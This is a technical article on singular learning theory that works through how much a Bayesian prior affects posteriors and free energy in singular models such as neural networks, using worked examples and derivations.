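# How much the choice of prior matters in singular models such as neural networks

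## What are singular models, and what does it mean for a posterior to concentrate?

Bayesian learning describes uncertainty about a model's parameters with a probability distribution. A learner starts with a prior, the distribution over the parameters before any data arrive, and combines it with the data to get a posterior. For the standard models in statistics, given enough data, people who start with different reasonable priors end up with nearly the same posterior.

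Neural networks are not standard models in this sense, because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. No amount of data can single out one of these settings, so the usual proofs do not apply. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since the end of the twentieth century using algebraic geometry, covers such models. It supports the strong claim that the geometry of the equally good weight settings largely determines where the posterior ends up, and that an ordinary prior changes little.

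### Prior, posterior and free energy

A coin example illustrates the terms prior, likelihood and posterior. Let w be the probability of heads, and let the prior φ(w) be uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose ten tosses give seven heads, in a particular order. The likelihood of w is the probability of that sequence given w, which is w⁷(1 − w)³. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to integrate to one. It peaks at 0.7 and has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

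The rescaling constant is the integral of prior times likelihood, Z = ∫ φ(w) w⁷(1 − w)³ dw. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood, because it is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Here it equals 1/1320. The free energy is minus its logarithm, F = −log Z, or about 7.19. The name comes from physics, and *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) sets out the correspondence term by term, with minus the log likelihood corresponding to energy.

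Restricting the integral to part of the parameter range gives the free energy of that part. For coins that favour heads (w above ½) it is 7.31, and for coins that favour tails it is 9.36. The difference of 2.06 is the log of the posterior odds, so the posterior puts e^2.06, or about 7.8, times as much probability on the heads side. Lower free energy means more posterior probability, and the same calculation applies to regions of a network's weight space.

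The coin's parameter w has two properties that a neural network's parameters lack. First, it has a meaning, so anyone who has handled coins can express a belief about it in the prior, for instance by putting most of the probability near ½. Second, data narrow it to a small range of values. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.014.

### Regular and singular models

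*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls a model regular if it is identifiable, meaning that different parameters always give different distributions, and its Fisher information matrix is positive-definite. The entry of that matrix in row i and column j is the average, over the data, of the slope of log p(x|w) in the i-th parameter times its slope in the j-th. A positive-definite matrix means that a small step in any direction in parameter space produces a detectable change in the distribution. If a step in some direction produces no change to leading order, the matrix has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse.

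A model that fails either condition is singular, though some authors count regular models as a special case of singular ones and call the rest "strictly singular." *The Loss Kernel* (2025) points out that singularity is a geometric property of the map from parameters to distributions, and that its definition does not involve learning.

In a regular model, as the number of data points n grows, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the single best parameter, with a width that shrinks like 1/√n. This result depends on approximating the log likelihood by a quadratic function. In a singular model, that quadratic is flat in some directions, so the approximation fails.

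Singular models are common. Watanabe's examples include mixture models, hidden Markov models, matrix factorisations and Boltzmann machines, and almost any model with hidden variables or layers is singular. Networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are an extreme case. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so every nontrivial setting of the weights lies on a curve of settings that give the same function. Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector.

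### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = a·tanh(bx)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, work through it, following a textbook example of Watanabe's. Inputs x are uniform on [0, 1], the observed output is f(x) plus standard normal noise, and the true function is zero, so the data are noise and nothing else. The natural measure of loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, the average log likelihood that the learner forfeits by using f in place of the truth. It comes to

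K(a, b) = ½ a²b² K₀(b), with K₀(b) = ∫₀¹ (tanh(bx)/b)² dx.

The factor K₀ is harmless: for b between −1 and 1 it stays between about 0.24 and 0.33. The loss is therefore zero exactly when ab = 0. If a = 0 the output weight is off and b can take any value. If b = 0 the hidden unit receives no signal and a can take any value. Every point on either axis is optimal, and the optimal set is a cross. (Wei and Lau restrict both weights to [0, 1], where only half of the cross is visible; letting them run from −1 to 1 shows all of it.)

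The Fisher matrix is degenerate on the cross and invertible everywhere else. For a network with Gaussian noise, the matrix is degenerate exactly when the derivatives of f with respect to the weights are linearly dependent as functions of x, as the introductory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains. Here the derivatives are tanh(bx) and a·x/cosh²(bx). The first is zero on the line b = 0, the second on the line a = 0, and both at the origin, where the whole matrix is zero. Off the cross, (a, b) and (−a, −b) still give the same function, so the model is not identifiable there either.

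At an ordinary point on one of the arms, one weight is free and the other has a normal quadratic penalty, so a statistician could delete the free weight and proceed as usual. This doesn't work at the crossing point, where all second derivatives of K vanish and K grows only with the fourth power of the distance. Counting the directions in which the loss curves upward would give the network an effective dimension of zero there, which is wrong because moving off both axes does change the function.

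The same problem can also occur when the true function is not zero. Wei and Lau plot the posterior of this network for a true parameter away from the cross, and at 5,000 data points it is still far from a bell curve.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory replaces the count of parameters with a measurement of volume. Take all parameters whose loss is within ε of the best, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of that set. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and the question is how fast. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the general law

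V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The whole number m is the multiplicity. A small λ means near-optimal parameters stay plentiful even at a strict tolerance.

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss is a quadratic form near the single optimum w₀, so the parameters with loss at most ε fill an ellipsoid. Each of its d axes has a length proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). When ε is small, the prior density is nearly constant across the ellipsoid and contributes the factor φ(w₀). Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvature of the loss and the prior density at w₀ affect only the constant c.

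Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, models the cross with the simplified loss a²b² on the square from −1 to 1 and finds a near-optimal area of order ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε). This gives λ = ½ and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two weights would have λ = 1. Wei and Lau obtain the same λ and m for the tanh network. Under a uniform prior, the near-optimal share of the square is √ε·(1 + ½ log 1/ε), which is about 0.8 per cent when ε is one millionth. For the regular loss a² + b², the share is πε/4, which is about ten thousand times smaller at the same ε.

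The gap between λ and d/2 widens in larger networks. For H tanh units and a true function of zero, Wei and Lau quote a formula of Aoyagi and Watanabe that reduces to λ = √H/2 when H is a perfect square. A network with 100 hidden units has 200 weights, so d/2 is 100, but λ is only 5. This is the most favourable case, because zero is the simplest function to represent. Murfet and colleagues find that λ rises as the true function becomes more complex relative to the model. In a singular model, λ depends on the model, the true function and the prior, so the architecture alone does not determine it.

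### Two senses of concentration

People who say that a posterior "concentrates" can mean either of two things, and in singular models these separate.

In one sense, concentration describes where on the optimal set of weights the probability gathers. After n data points the posterior weights each parameter by roughly exp(−nK), so most of the probability lies on parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. On the cross, these parameters cluster increasingly near the centre as n grows. The middle square, where both weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, covers 1 per cent of the whole area. It contains 18 per cent of the area where the loss is within ε of the best at ε = 10⁻⁴, 42 per cent at 10⁻⁶ and 55 per cent at 10⁻⁸. This share grows slowly because the centre and the arms have the same exponent, ½, and differ only in multiplicity.

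The posterior concentrates faster when the exponents differ. The one-parameter loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ has two perfect solutions, at −1 and at 1. The near-optimal interval around −1 has a length of order ε^(1/2), and the one around 1 has a length of order ε^(1/4). The interval around 1 is 28 times as long as the other at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 283 times as long at ε = 10⁻⁸. A solution's local learning coefficient is the learning coefficient of its neighbourhood, which is ½ for the solution at −1 and ¼ for the solution at 1. Levine states the general result that, among parameters that fit the truth exactly, the posterior share of the neighbourhoods with the smallest local coefficient grows with n.

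Recent work on interpretability builds on this picture. *Patterning* (2026) uses the local learning coefficient to explain which of several algorithms with equal loss the posterior favours. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes Bayesian learning as a selection between separate regions of weight space as the dataset grows. Watanabe shows that when regions differ in both loss and λ, most of the posterior mass can jump abruptly from one region to another as n increases.

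The other sense of concentration is how fast the predicted function approaches the truth. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the model's outputs over the posterior. If the model contains the truth, the expected divergence between the true distribution and this averaged prediction is λ/n to leading order, a result that Watanabe reviews along with the volume law. This leading term is 1/(2n) for the tanh network, compared with 1/n for a regular model with two parameters. When statisticians measure the error by a distance between functions, they call the speed at which it shrinks a contraction rate.

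In a regular model, a posterior that concentrates on the true function also concentrates on the best parameter. On the cross, it can concentrate on the true function without settling on a single parameter, because every point there computes the zero function. The limiting prediction is the same whether the posterior sits at the centre or spreads along the arms, so a prior might strongly affect which weights the posterior favours without affecting the predictions. In larger networks, however, the choice among optimal weights can affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Levine notes that two mechanisms can agree on all inputs from the training source and disagree on others. In that case, the network's behaviour on those other inputs depends on where its weights lie in the optimal set.

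### The claim about priors

The claim has two parts, which need different kinds of support.

The first is mathematical. The free energy grows like λ log n, where n is the sample size, and an ordinary prior affects only the bounded remainder. An ordinary prior is a smooth density, fixed in advance and positive on the optimal set. The volume law suggests why its effect is bounded. If the prior density lies between two positive constants, replacing it with a uniform density changes V(ε) by at most a bounded factor and leaves the exponent unchanged.

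The restriction to ordinary priors is essential because a prior that falls to zero at the optimum affects λ. *Dead Directions* (2026) shows how the exponent depends on the order at which the prior vanishes. The statement is also about large n. At actual sample sizes, the constant can still matter, because it may be large and the logarithm grows slowly.

The second part is that a network's weights have no fixed interpretation through which a person could express a belief. Watanabe lists this among the difficulties that singularities cause for AI alignment. Because the model is not identifiable, he writes, "each element of the parameter does not have any concrete meaning", and so personal knowledge about the data cannot determine the prior. In the tanh network, for example, someone may believe that the output responds only weakly to the input. The slope of the function near x = 0 is ab, so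 that is a belief about a product, and it implies nothing definite about a or b. Watanabe advises treating the prior as one more component of the model rather than as anyone's belief, and tuning it by cross-validation or by the free energy.

This second argument is easier to challenge. A weight may mean nothing on its own, but a prior over all the weights together still fixes a distribution over functions, whether or not anybody intended it. If a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the slope ab falls between −0.1 and 0.1 with probability 0.33. A uniform prior on the slope itself would give 0.1, so the apparently neutral prior on the weights makes nearly flat functions about three times as likely.

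## Why does an ordinary prior add only a constant term?

Suppose two priors for the same model have densities whose ratio lies between 1/c and c at every parameter. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over the prior, so the two marginal likelihoods differ by a factor of at most c, and the free energies differ by at most log c. This bound holds for every dataset, whatever its size or source. Such a c exists for any two continuous, strictly positive priors on a closed and bounded parameter space.

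A shift of at most log c becomes unimportant if other parts of the free energy keep growing with the data. Watanabe's formula gives their growth:

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term of constant order.

Here L_n(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the n data points, and w₀ is an optimal parameter. The first term is the score of w₀ and does not involve the prior. The learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m come from the volume law. The derivation follows Watanabe and shows which term the prior affects.

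### Rewriting the loss as a product of powers

Let K(w) be the excess loss, meaning the expected loss at w minus the expected loss at w₀, and let K_n(w) be the same difference averaged over the n data points. Dividing the likelihood by its value at w₀ gives

F_n = nL_n(w₀) − log Z_n, with Z_n = ∫ e^(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

Z_n is the marginal likelihood relative to the optimum. K_n differs from K because of sampling noise. The noise is easier to handle at the end, so we first assume that K_n equals K.

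The integral is hard to evaluate near a crossing, where no quadratic function approximates K. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities gets around this. For any analytic K (one that equals its Taylor series near each point), there is a change of coordinates w = g(u) after which, in each of finitely many patches,

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), or u^(2k) for short,

φ(g(u)) · |g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|, or b(u)|u^h| for short.

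The k's and h's are non-negative whole numbers, and |g′(u)| is the Jacobian, the factor by which the change of coordinates scales volume. The function b(u) is strictly positive.

The regular loss a² + b² is a sum, so it is not yet in this form. Setting a = u₁ and b = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²), with Jacobian |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so rescaling u₁ absorbs it and leaves a loss that depends only on u₁, with k₁ = 1 and h₁ = 1. A second patch with a and b swapped covers the remaining directions. Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues note in *Evidence bounds in singular models* that even regular models typically need such a change of variables. The loss a²b² of the cross is already a product, with k = (1, 1) and h = (0, 0).

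The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, where the ratio counts as infinite if k_j = 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share this smallest value. For a² + b², the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2, as expected. For the cross, both ratios are ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also work through a more involved example from Watanabe, a network with two hidden units and four weights, f(x) = a(e^(bx) − 1) + c(e^(dx) − 1), where the true function is zero. In the resolved coordinates, k and h are both (1, 1, 0, 2). The four ratios are 1, 1, infinity and ¾, so λ = ¾ and m = 1. This λ is smaller than half the number of weights, which is 2.

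### From the exponents to the free energy

The ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) has a simple probabilistic meaning, which Bhattacharya and colleagues use to derive the formula without Watanabe's heavier machinery. Set b(u) = 1 for the moment, let each u_j run from 0 to 1, and draw u at random with a density proportional to u^h. The excess loss T = u^(2k) is then a random number, and

−log T = −2k₁ log u₁ − 2k₂ log u₂ − … − 2k_d log u_d.

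The terms are independent, and the j-th exceeds z with probability e^(−rz), where r = (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). A very small loss means a very large sum, which most likely comes from the term with the lowest rate because its tail is the heaviest. If m terms tie for the lowest rate λ, the probability that the sum exceeds z is of order z^(m−1)e^(−λz). Substituting z = log(1/ε) recovers the volume law.

Z_n is the average of e^(−nT) over the prior. Parameters with a loss far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to it, and those with a loss below 1/n count at nearly their full prior weight. So Z_n is of the same order as the prior probability that the loss is below 1/n, namely n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Therefore −log Z_n is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, with constants that do not depend on n.

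A smooth prior that is positive on the optimal set has no zeros there, so it contributes no powers of u. Those powers come from the Jacobian, and the prior enters only as a factor of b(u). On a bounded region, that factor can shift the free energy only by a bounded amount. Watanabe's full expansion shows that, to leading order, b(u) matters only at points where all m coordinates with the lowest ratio are zero, so the prior density elsewhere does not affect the limiting constant.

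Sampling noise is the remaining step. In the original coordinates it is badly behaved near a singularity, because it has to be compared with the square root of K, and both go to zero. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example (aX + bY)/√(a² + b²), where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. This has no limit at a = b = 0, since its value depends on the direction of approach. With a = u₁ and b = u₁u₂ it becomes (X + u₂Y)/√(1 + u₂²), up to a sign, which is an ordinary function of the direction u₂. The same change of coordinates works in general and gives

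nK_n(g(u)) = nu^(2k) − √n · u^k · ξ_n(u),

where ξ_n(u) is a random function that converges to a Gaussian process (a random function whose values are jointly normal). The region that matters has nu^(2k) of order one. There the noise term is of order one as well, so it adds a random amount to the free energy that does not grow with n.

The formula also holds region by region. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a small ball around one solution, with the local learning coefficient in place of λ. The prior probability of the ball then goes into the constant term. If two regions both fit the truth exactly, with coefficients λ₁ < λ₂ and multiplicity one, the posterior odds in favour of the first are n^(λ₂−λ₁) times a factor that does not grow with n. The prior odds are part of that factor. A prior can put much more probability on one region than the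 other, but the power of n is the same for every ordinary prior.

### The cross, worked out

We can compute the integral for the cross by hand. For the regression y = abx plus standard normal noise, with a true slope of zero and inputs whose mean square is one, the excess loss is a²b²/2. The prior is uniform on the square where a and b each range from −1 to 1, so its density is ¼.

The four quadrants contribute equally, so only the size of the product, s = |ab|, matters. When |a| and |b| are uniform between 0 and 1, s has density −log s. Hence

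Z_n = ∫₀¹ (−log s) e^(−ns²/2) ds.

Substituting s = x/√n turns this into

Z_n = (1/√n) ∫₀^√n (½ log n − log x) e^(−x²/2) dx.

For large n the upper limit is effectively infinite. The integral of e^(−x²/2) from zero to infinity is √(π/2), about 1.25, and half of that multiplies log n. The other part is a constant, so

Z_n ≈ (0.63 log n + 0.80)/√n.

The leading part of Z_n is 0.63 · log n/√n, which matches λ = ½ and m = 2. It contributes ½ log n − log log n + 0.47 to the free energy. With both parts included, −log Z_n is 1.82 at n = 1,000 and 4.66 at n = 1,000,000.

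For a different smooth prior, hold a fixed and integrate over b. When |a| is well above 1/√n the result is close to φ(a, 0) · √(2π/n)/|a|. Integrating 1/|a| outwards from about 1/√n gives equal amounts for each doubling of the distance from the centre. A larger n adds more doublings, and all the new ones are close to the crossing point. The density at the crossing therefore determines the leading term:

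Z_n ≈ √(2π) · φ(0, 0) · log n/√n.

The uniform density of ¼ gives 0.63 again. If each weight instead has a normal prior with standard deviation ½, cut off at −1 and 1, the density at the crossing is about 0.70. This is 2.8 times the uniform density, so it lowers the free energy by log 2.8, or 1.03, in the limit of large n. The difference in free energy approaches this limit slowly, reaching 0.64 at n = 1,000 and 0.84 at n = 1,000,000, because the density along the arms still affects it at those sizes and that influence shrinks only like 1/log n.

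### The same is true of regular models

None of this makes priors weaker in singular models than in regular ones. In a regular model with d parameters, the integral over the neighbourhood of w₀ is Gaussian and equals φ(w₀)(2π/n)^(d/2)/√(det I), where I is the Fisher information matrix at w₀. Taking minus the log, and measuring the fit at the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ, gives

F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n − log φ(w₀) + ½ log det I − (d/2) log 2π.

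The first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to compare models. The BIC omits the prior, and Watanabe notes that it differs from the free energy by a random amount of constant order. In the coin example, a prior with twice the uniform prior's density at the true w gives a free energy that is lower by log 2, or about 0.69, and more tosses neither increase nor remove this difference.

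The BIC gives the wrong growing term for singular models. On the cross, its penalty would be log n, or 6.9 at n = 1,000, while the integral gives 1.8. Rao's *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* studies linear models whose marginal likelihood has a closed form and proves that the leading error of the BIC is (d/2 − λ) log n. One of these models builds its outputs from a dictionary of components. Adding redundant components that span the same space does not change the leading term of the true free energy, but each one increases the BIC's penalty.

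Regular and singular models differ in how the prior's shape affects the posterior. A regular posterior is so narrow that the prior density is nearly constant across it. The factor φ(w₀) therefore cancels when the posterior is normalized, and the limiting bell curve does not depend on the prior.

In a singular model that cancellation can fail. Consider a model with two inputs,

f(x) = a(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ),

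where a is the strength of the response and θ its direction. Let the inputs be uncorrelated with mean square one, add standard normal noise, and let the true function be zero. The excess loss is a²/2 for every θ, so the optimal set is the line a = 0, on which θ is free. This model has λ = ½ and m = 1, and b(u) on the optimal line is proportional to the prior density φ(0, θ). As n grows, the posterior density of the direction θ approaches

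φ(0, θ) · e^(ξ(θ)²/2),

rescaled to integrate to one. Here ξ(θ) measures how far the noise happens to line up with direction θ, and its variance is one at every n. The data do tilt the posterior, but by an amount that stays random and does not grow. In half of all datasets they favour the best direction over the worst by a factor of less than two, whether n is a thousand or a billion. If someone's prior gives one direction ten times the density of another, most of that preference will usually still be there in the limit.

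On the cross, the prior's shape gradually stops mattering, because the posterior slowly concentrates at the crossing point and only the prior's density there still has an effect. The prior permanently affects the relative weights of optimal parameters only when several of them share the smallest exponent and the largest multiplicity, so that none comes to dominate the others. These parameters can form a curve or surface, as in the direction model, or be separate points.

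### Prediction error and singular fluctuation

The expected generalisation error, λ/n to leading order, contains no contribution from an ordinary prior, and the free energy shows why. The expected loss of a Bayesian prediction after n data points equals the expected free energy at n + 1 minus the expected free energy at n. A constant cancels in that subtraction. What remains of λ log n is λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. (Watanabe proves the result separately, because the small terms that the free energy formula leaves out might not cancel so neatly.)

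So when n is large, tuning an ordinary prior by cross-validation can improve the average error only through terms smaller than 1/n. The gain may be bigger with less data.

On average, the training error is lower than the generalisation error by 2ν/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. The log likelihood of each data point has a variance over the posterior, and ν is half the expected sum of these variances in the limit of large n. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026) describes ν as a measure of how much posterior fluctuation remains in directions that affect predictions. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν is d/2 for every ordinary prior.

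In a singular model, ν is an average over the optimal set, weighted partly by b(u), so the prior can change ν. In the direction model, for example, all points with a = 0 compute the same function, but at finite n the posterior still has a of order 1/√n, so θ slightly affects the predictions. If the prior puts nearly all its probability close to one direction, the model behaves like a regression with a single parameter, and ν is close to 0.50. With a uniform prior over directions, ν is about 0.70, because the posterior can fit the noise in whichever direction it points. The expected gap between training and test error is then 1.4/n instead of 1/n, but λ and the expected test error are the same for both priors.

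The prior can also affect the error on an individual dataset at order 1/n. Watanabe's expression for that error has a random part that depends on b(u) and averages to zero over datasets. Two ordinary priors can therefore have equal average errors while doing well on different datasets.

### What the theorem assumes

The elementary bound at the start of this section requires only that the ratio of the two priors be bounded. The formula with λ requires further conditions, which Lau and colleagues list. They stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that most can be relaxed case by case.

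Hironaka's theorem applies to analytic functions, and not all smooth functions are analytic. For a single weight w between −1 and 1, the loss e^(−1/w²) is so flat at zero that the parameters with loss below 1/n fill an interval of width about 2/√(log n). The free energy then grows like ½ log log n, slower than any positive multiple of log n, so no positive λ describes it. Replacing one ordinary prior with another still shifts the free energy only by a constant. Watanabe relaxes the condition slightly, requiring only that K be an analytic function times a strictly positive one. ReLU networks have kinks, so they fall outside the simplest version of the theory, although Watanabe lists deep convolutional ReLU networks among the models whose learning coefficients researchers have worked out.

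Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that the parameter space is compact (closed and bounded), because otherwise they would need extra conditions on how the likelihood behaves far away. Priors on neural networks usually violate this assumption, since they are normal distributions over all real numbers. This is often harmless. On the cross with independent standard normal priors, for example, the leading term is still √(2π) · φ(0, 0) · log n/√n, which here is 0.40 · log n/√n. But the optimal set is now unbounded, so whether the integral is finite depends on the prior. A flat prior over the whole plane, which is harmless in many regular problems, gives an infinite marginal likelihood on the cross at every sample size, so there is no posterior.

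By definition, an ordinary prior is positive on the optimal set. A density that vanishes or diverges there changes the exponents h_j and may change λ.

Let r(x, w) be the log likelihood of a data point x at w₀ minus its log likelihood at w. **Relatively finite variance** requires the average of r² to be at most a constant times the average of r, which is K(w). This keeps the noise small wherever the excess loss is small. The condition holds automatically if the model is regular or contains the truth. It also implies that all optimal parameters give the same distribution.

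The assumption fails, for example, when a coin is fair but the model allows only w = 0.4 or w = 0.6. These two values give different distributions but are equally wrong, so both are optimal. Their log likelihoods differ by 0.41 times the number of heads minus tails. After 1,000 tosses this difference has a standard deviation of about 13, and it keeps growing like √n. Chance therefore moves the posterior back and forth between the two values, and a fixed preference in the prior soon has little effect by comparison. Real data probably do not come from any setting of a given network's weights, and Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for experiments on such data.

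The "constant" term is constant only in the sample size n, which goes to infinity while the model and the prior stay fixed. With independent normal priors on d weights, halving every standard deviation multiplies the density at the origin by 2^d, which can change the free energy by as much as 0.69 per weight. For a network with millions of weights, the total change may far exceed λ log n at any sample size anyone could collect. Watanabe cautions that even a huge sample is far smaller than infinity for a deep network.

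## How much data does it take to outweigh a prior?

The amount of data needed depends on how the solutions differ apart from their prior probability. If one predicts worse than the other, the evidence against it grows in proportion to n, and even an extreme prior soon matters little. The evidence grows only like log n if they predict equally well and differ only in λ, so the same prior can outweigh the evidence from any realistic dataset.

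Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare two regions of weight space by their posterior log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their posterior probabilities. They have in mind a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair. Let region S surround a simple solution and region A a more accurate but more complex one. Let δ be the extra loss per example at S, and let Δλ be the amount by which the local learning coefficient at A exceeds the one at S. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

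log-odds of S over A = −nδ + Δλ log n + C.

Log-odds are measured here in nats, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The constant C includes the prior, the curvature of the loss around each solution, and some random terms that do not grow with n. If the multiplicities differ, the log-odds also include a log log n term. The calculations below first treat C as the prior alone, so prior odds of a billion to one against S give C = −20.7.

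### From the simple solution to the accurate one

With C = 0, region S has the higher posterior probability as long as n/log n is below Δλ/δ. Since n/log n keeps growing after the first few examples, A must eventually become more probable than S. The posterior first concentrates around a simple, less accurate solution, then switches to the accurate one at a critical sample size. This is called internal model selection in singular learning theory.

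Suppose that the simple solution fits worse than a more complex one by 0.001 nats per example, and that its λ is lower by 50. Its lead in log posterior odds grows until n = 50,000, where it reaches 491 nats, and then shrinks to zero near n = 671,000. Around that point, the odds switch abruptly from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it, within about 10,000 examples.

A prior of a billion to one against the simple solution moves the switch only to about 648,000 examples. Near the switch, each nat of prior preference offsets slightly more than 1/δ examples, here about 1,080, so 20.7 nats offset roughly 22,000 examples, or 3 per cent of the total. To keep the simple solution from ever being favoured, the prior would have to outweigh those 491 nats, with odds of about 10²¹³ to one.

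Random variation in the data moves the switch by more than this prior does, because the loss gap in the formula is measured on the sample and so differs between datasets. If A matches the true distribution and S is close to it, the total log likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of about √(2δn), which is 37 nats at the switch. Two people with the same prior and different datasets would typically see the switch at sample sizes that differ by tens of thousands of examples.

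The result in this example depends heavily on the λ gap of 50. The table keeps the loss gap at 0.001 and varies the λ gap.

| λ gap | Switch with C = 0 | Prior a billion to one against S | Prior a billion to one for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 671,000 | 648,000 | 693,000 |
| 10 | 117,000 | 94,000 | 139,000 |
| 2 | 19,800 | S never leads | 42,000 |

In the last row, the simple solution's largest lead is only 13.2 nats, or about 540,000 to one. A billion-to-one prior for the accurate solution outweighs that lead, so the posterior favours the accurate solution from the start and the phase of learning in which it would favour the simple one disappears. In the first row, the same prior was only a 3 per cent correction.

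### A switch observed in a small network

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tested this account on a network with 18 parameters. The input has six features, and only one is active at a time. The network compresses the input to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Each feature has a column of two weights, which can be plotted as a point in the plane. In good solutions, these points form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five features and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

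The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The difference in λ comes from three parameters, the two weights and the bias of the sixth feature. They can vary in the pentagon without affecting the loss but are fixed in the hexagon, and each fixed parameter adds ½ to λ.

Chen and colleagues used a standard normal prior on every parameter. Its log density falls by half the squared length of the parameter vector, and the hexagon's weights are larger, so the prior favours the pentagon by 2.75 nats. Putting the three gaps into the log-odds formula gives a critical sample size of 601. To check this, Chen and colleagues used a Markov chain method to sample from the posterior for ten datasets at each n, and counted the polygon's corners in every sample. The posterior shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700.

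Without the prior term, the formula gives 445. The prior therefore delays the predicted switch by about a third, and including it brings the prediction much closer to what the sampler found. This is some evidence that the constant matters at such sample sizes, but the close match may be partly luck. Chen and colleagues assume that the prior's density makes up most of the constant, and they describe the constant terms as "not well-understood". For another transition, from a four-cornered arrangement to the pentagon, the prior moves the predicted switch from 327 to 380. They caution that the classification of samples becomes uncertain below about n = 400, and that small errors in λ or in the constant greatly affect predictions at low n.

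Halving the standard deviation of the normal prior quadruples the prior term to 11 nats, which would move the switch from 601 to about 1,040 if the rest of the constant stayed the same.

### When the losses are equal

If δ = 0, the posterior odds in favour of the simple solution grow like n^Δλ. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, study a case where δ is exactly 0. Their parameters are the codes of Turing machines, extended so that each entry in a code can be a probability distribution over symbols instead of a single symbol. Two machines that give the right answer on every input have the same likelihood on every dataset, even if they work differently inside, so the term in n drops out.

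Now suppose the prior is a billion to one against the solution with the smaller λ. The odds become even when n^Δλ = 10⁹:

| λ gap | Sample size at which the odds are even |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63 |
| 1 | 10⁹ |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁸ |
| 0, but multiplicity higher by one | e^(10⁹), a number with over 400 million digits |

The log-odds formula describes large samples, and 63 examples are far too few to trust it, particularly in a model with enough weights for λ to differ by 5, so the first entry isn't a real prediction. It means only that the prior's preference would probably be gone by the time the formula applies. In the third entry, λ differs by ½, which corresponds to a single extra free direction, and overcoming the prior with that difference alone would take a billion billion examples. Murfet and Troiani call λ a starting point for the theory and expect the lower-order terms to matter in program synthesis.

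At a million examples, changing the λ gap by 1.5 shifts the log-odds by 1.5 × 13.8 = 20.7 nats, exactly as much as a billion-to-one prior. *Patterning* proposes changing the training data to raise the λ of an unwanted solution while keeping that of the wanted one the same. Unlike the effect of changing the prior, the effect of this change on the log-odds grows with n.

### When everything ties

If two solutions make the same predictions and have the same λ and multiplicity, they can differ only in the constant, so the prior's preference between them does not fade with more data. The direction θ in the earlier two-input model is an example.

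The condition about predictions is needed because, when equally good solutions disagree about individual examples, chance determines which one fits the data better, as in the earlier model of a fair coin that allows only w = 0.4 or w = 0.6. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) show in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* that the expected free energy gains a term proportional to −√n in this case. In their example, a single S-shaped unit has to fit a symmetric, flat-topped bump. It can follow either the rising side or the falling side but not both, so two mirror-image solutions are equally good.

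The √n term grows faster than log n, so it eventually far outweighs both the λ gap and the prior. In the coin model, the standard deviation of the log-odds reaches 20.7 nats, equivalent to odds of a billion to one, after about 2,600 tosses. After a million tosses, a value with a billion-to-one prior against it comes out ahead in 48 per cent of datasets, compared with 50 per cent under an even prior.

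### How large the constant can be

All the priors so far were worth about 20 nats or less. Twenty nats corresponds to odds of roughly a billion to one, which is an extreme opinion about two hypotheses that a person can name but very little for a density over the weights of a large network.

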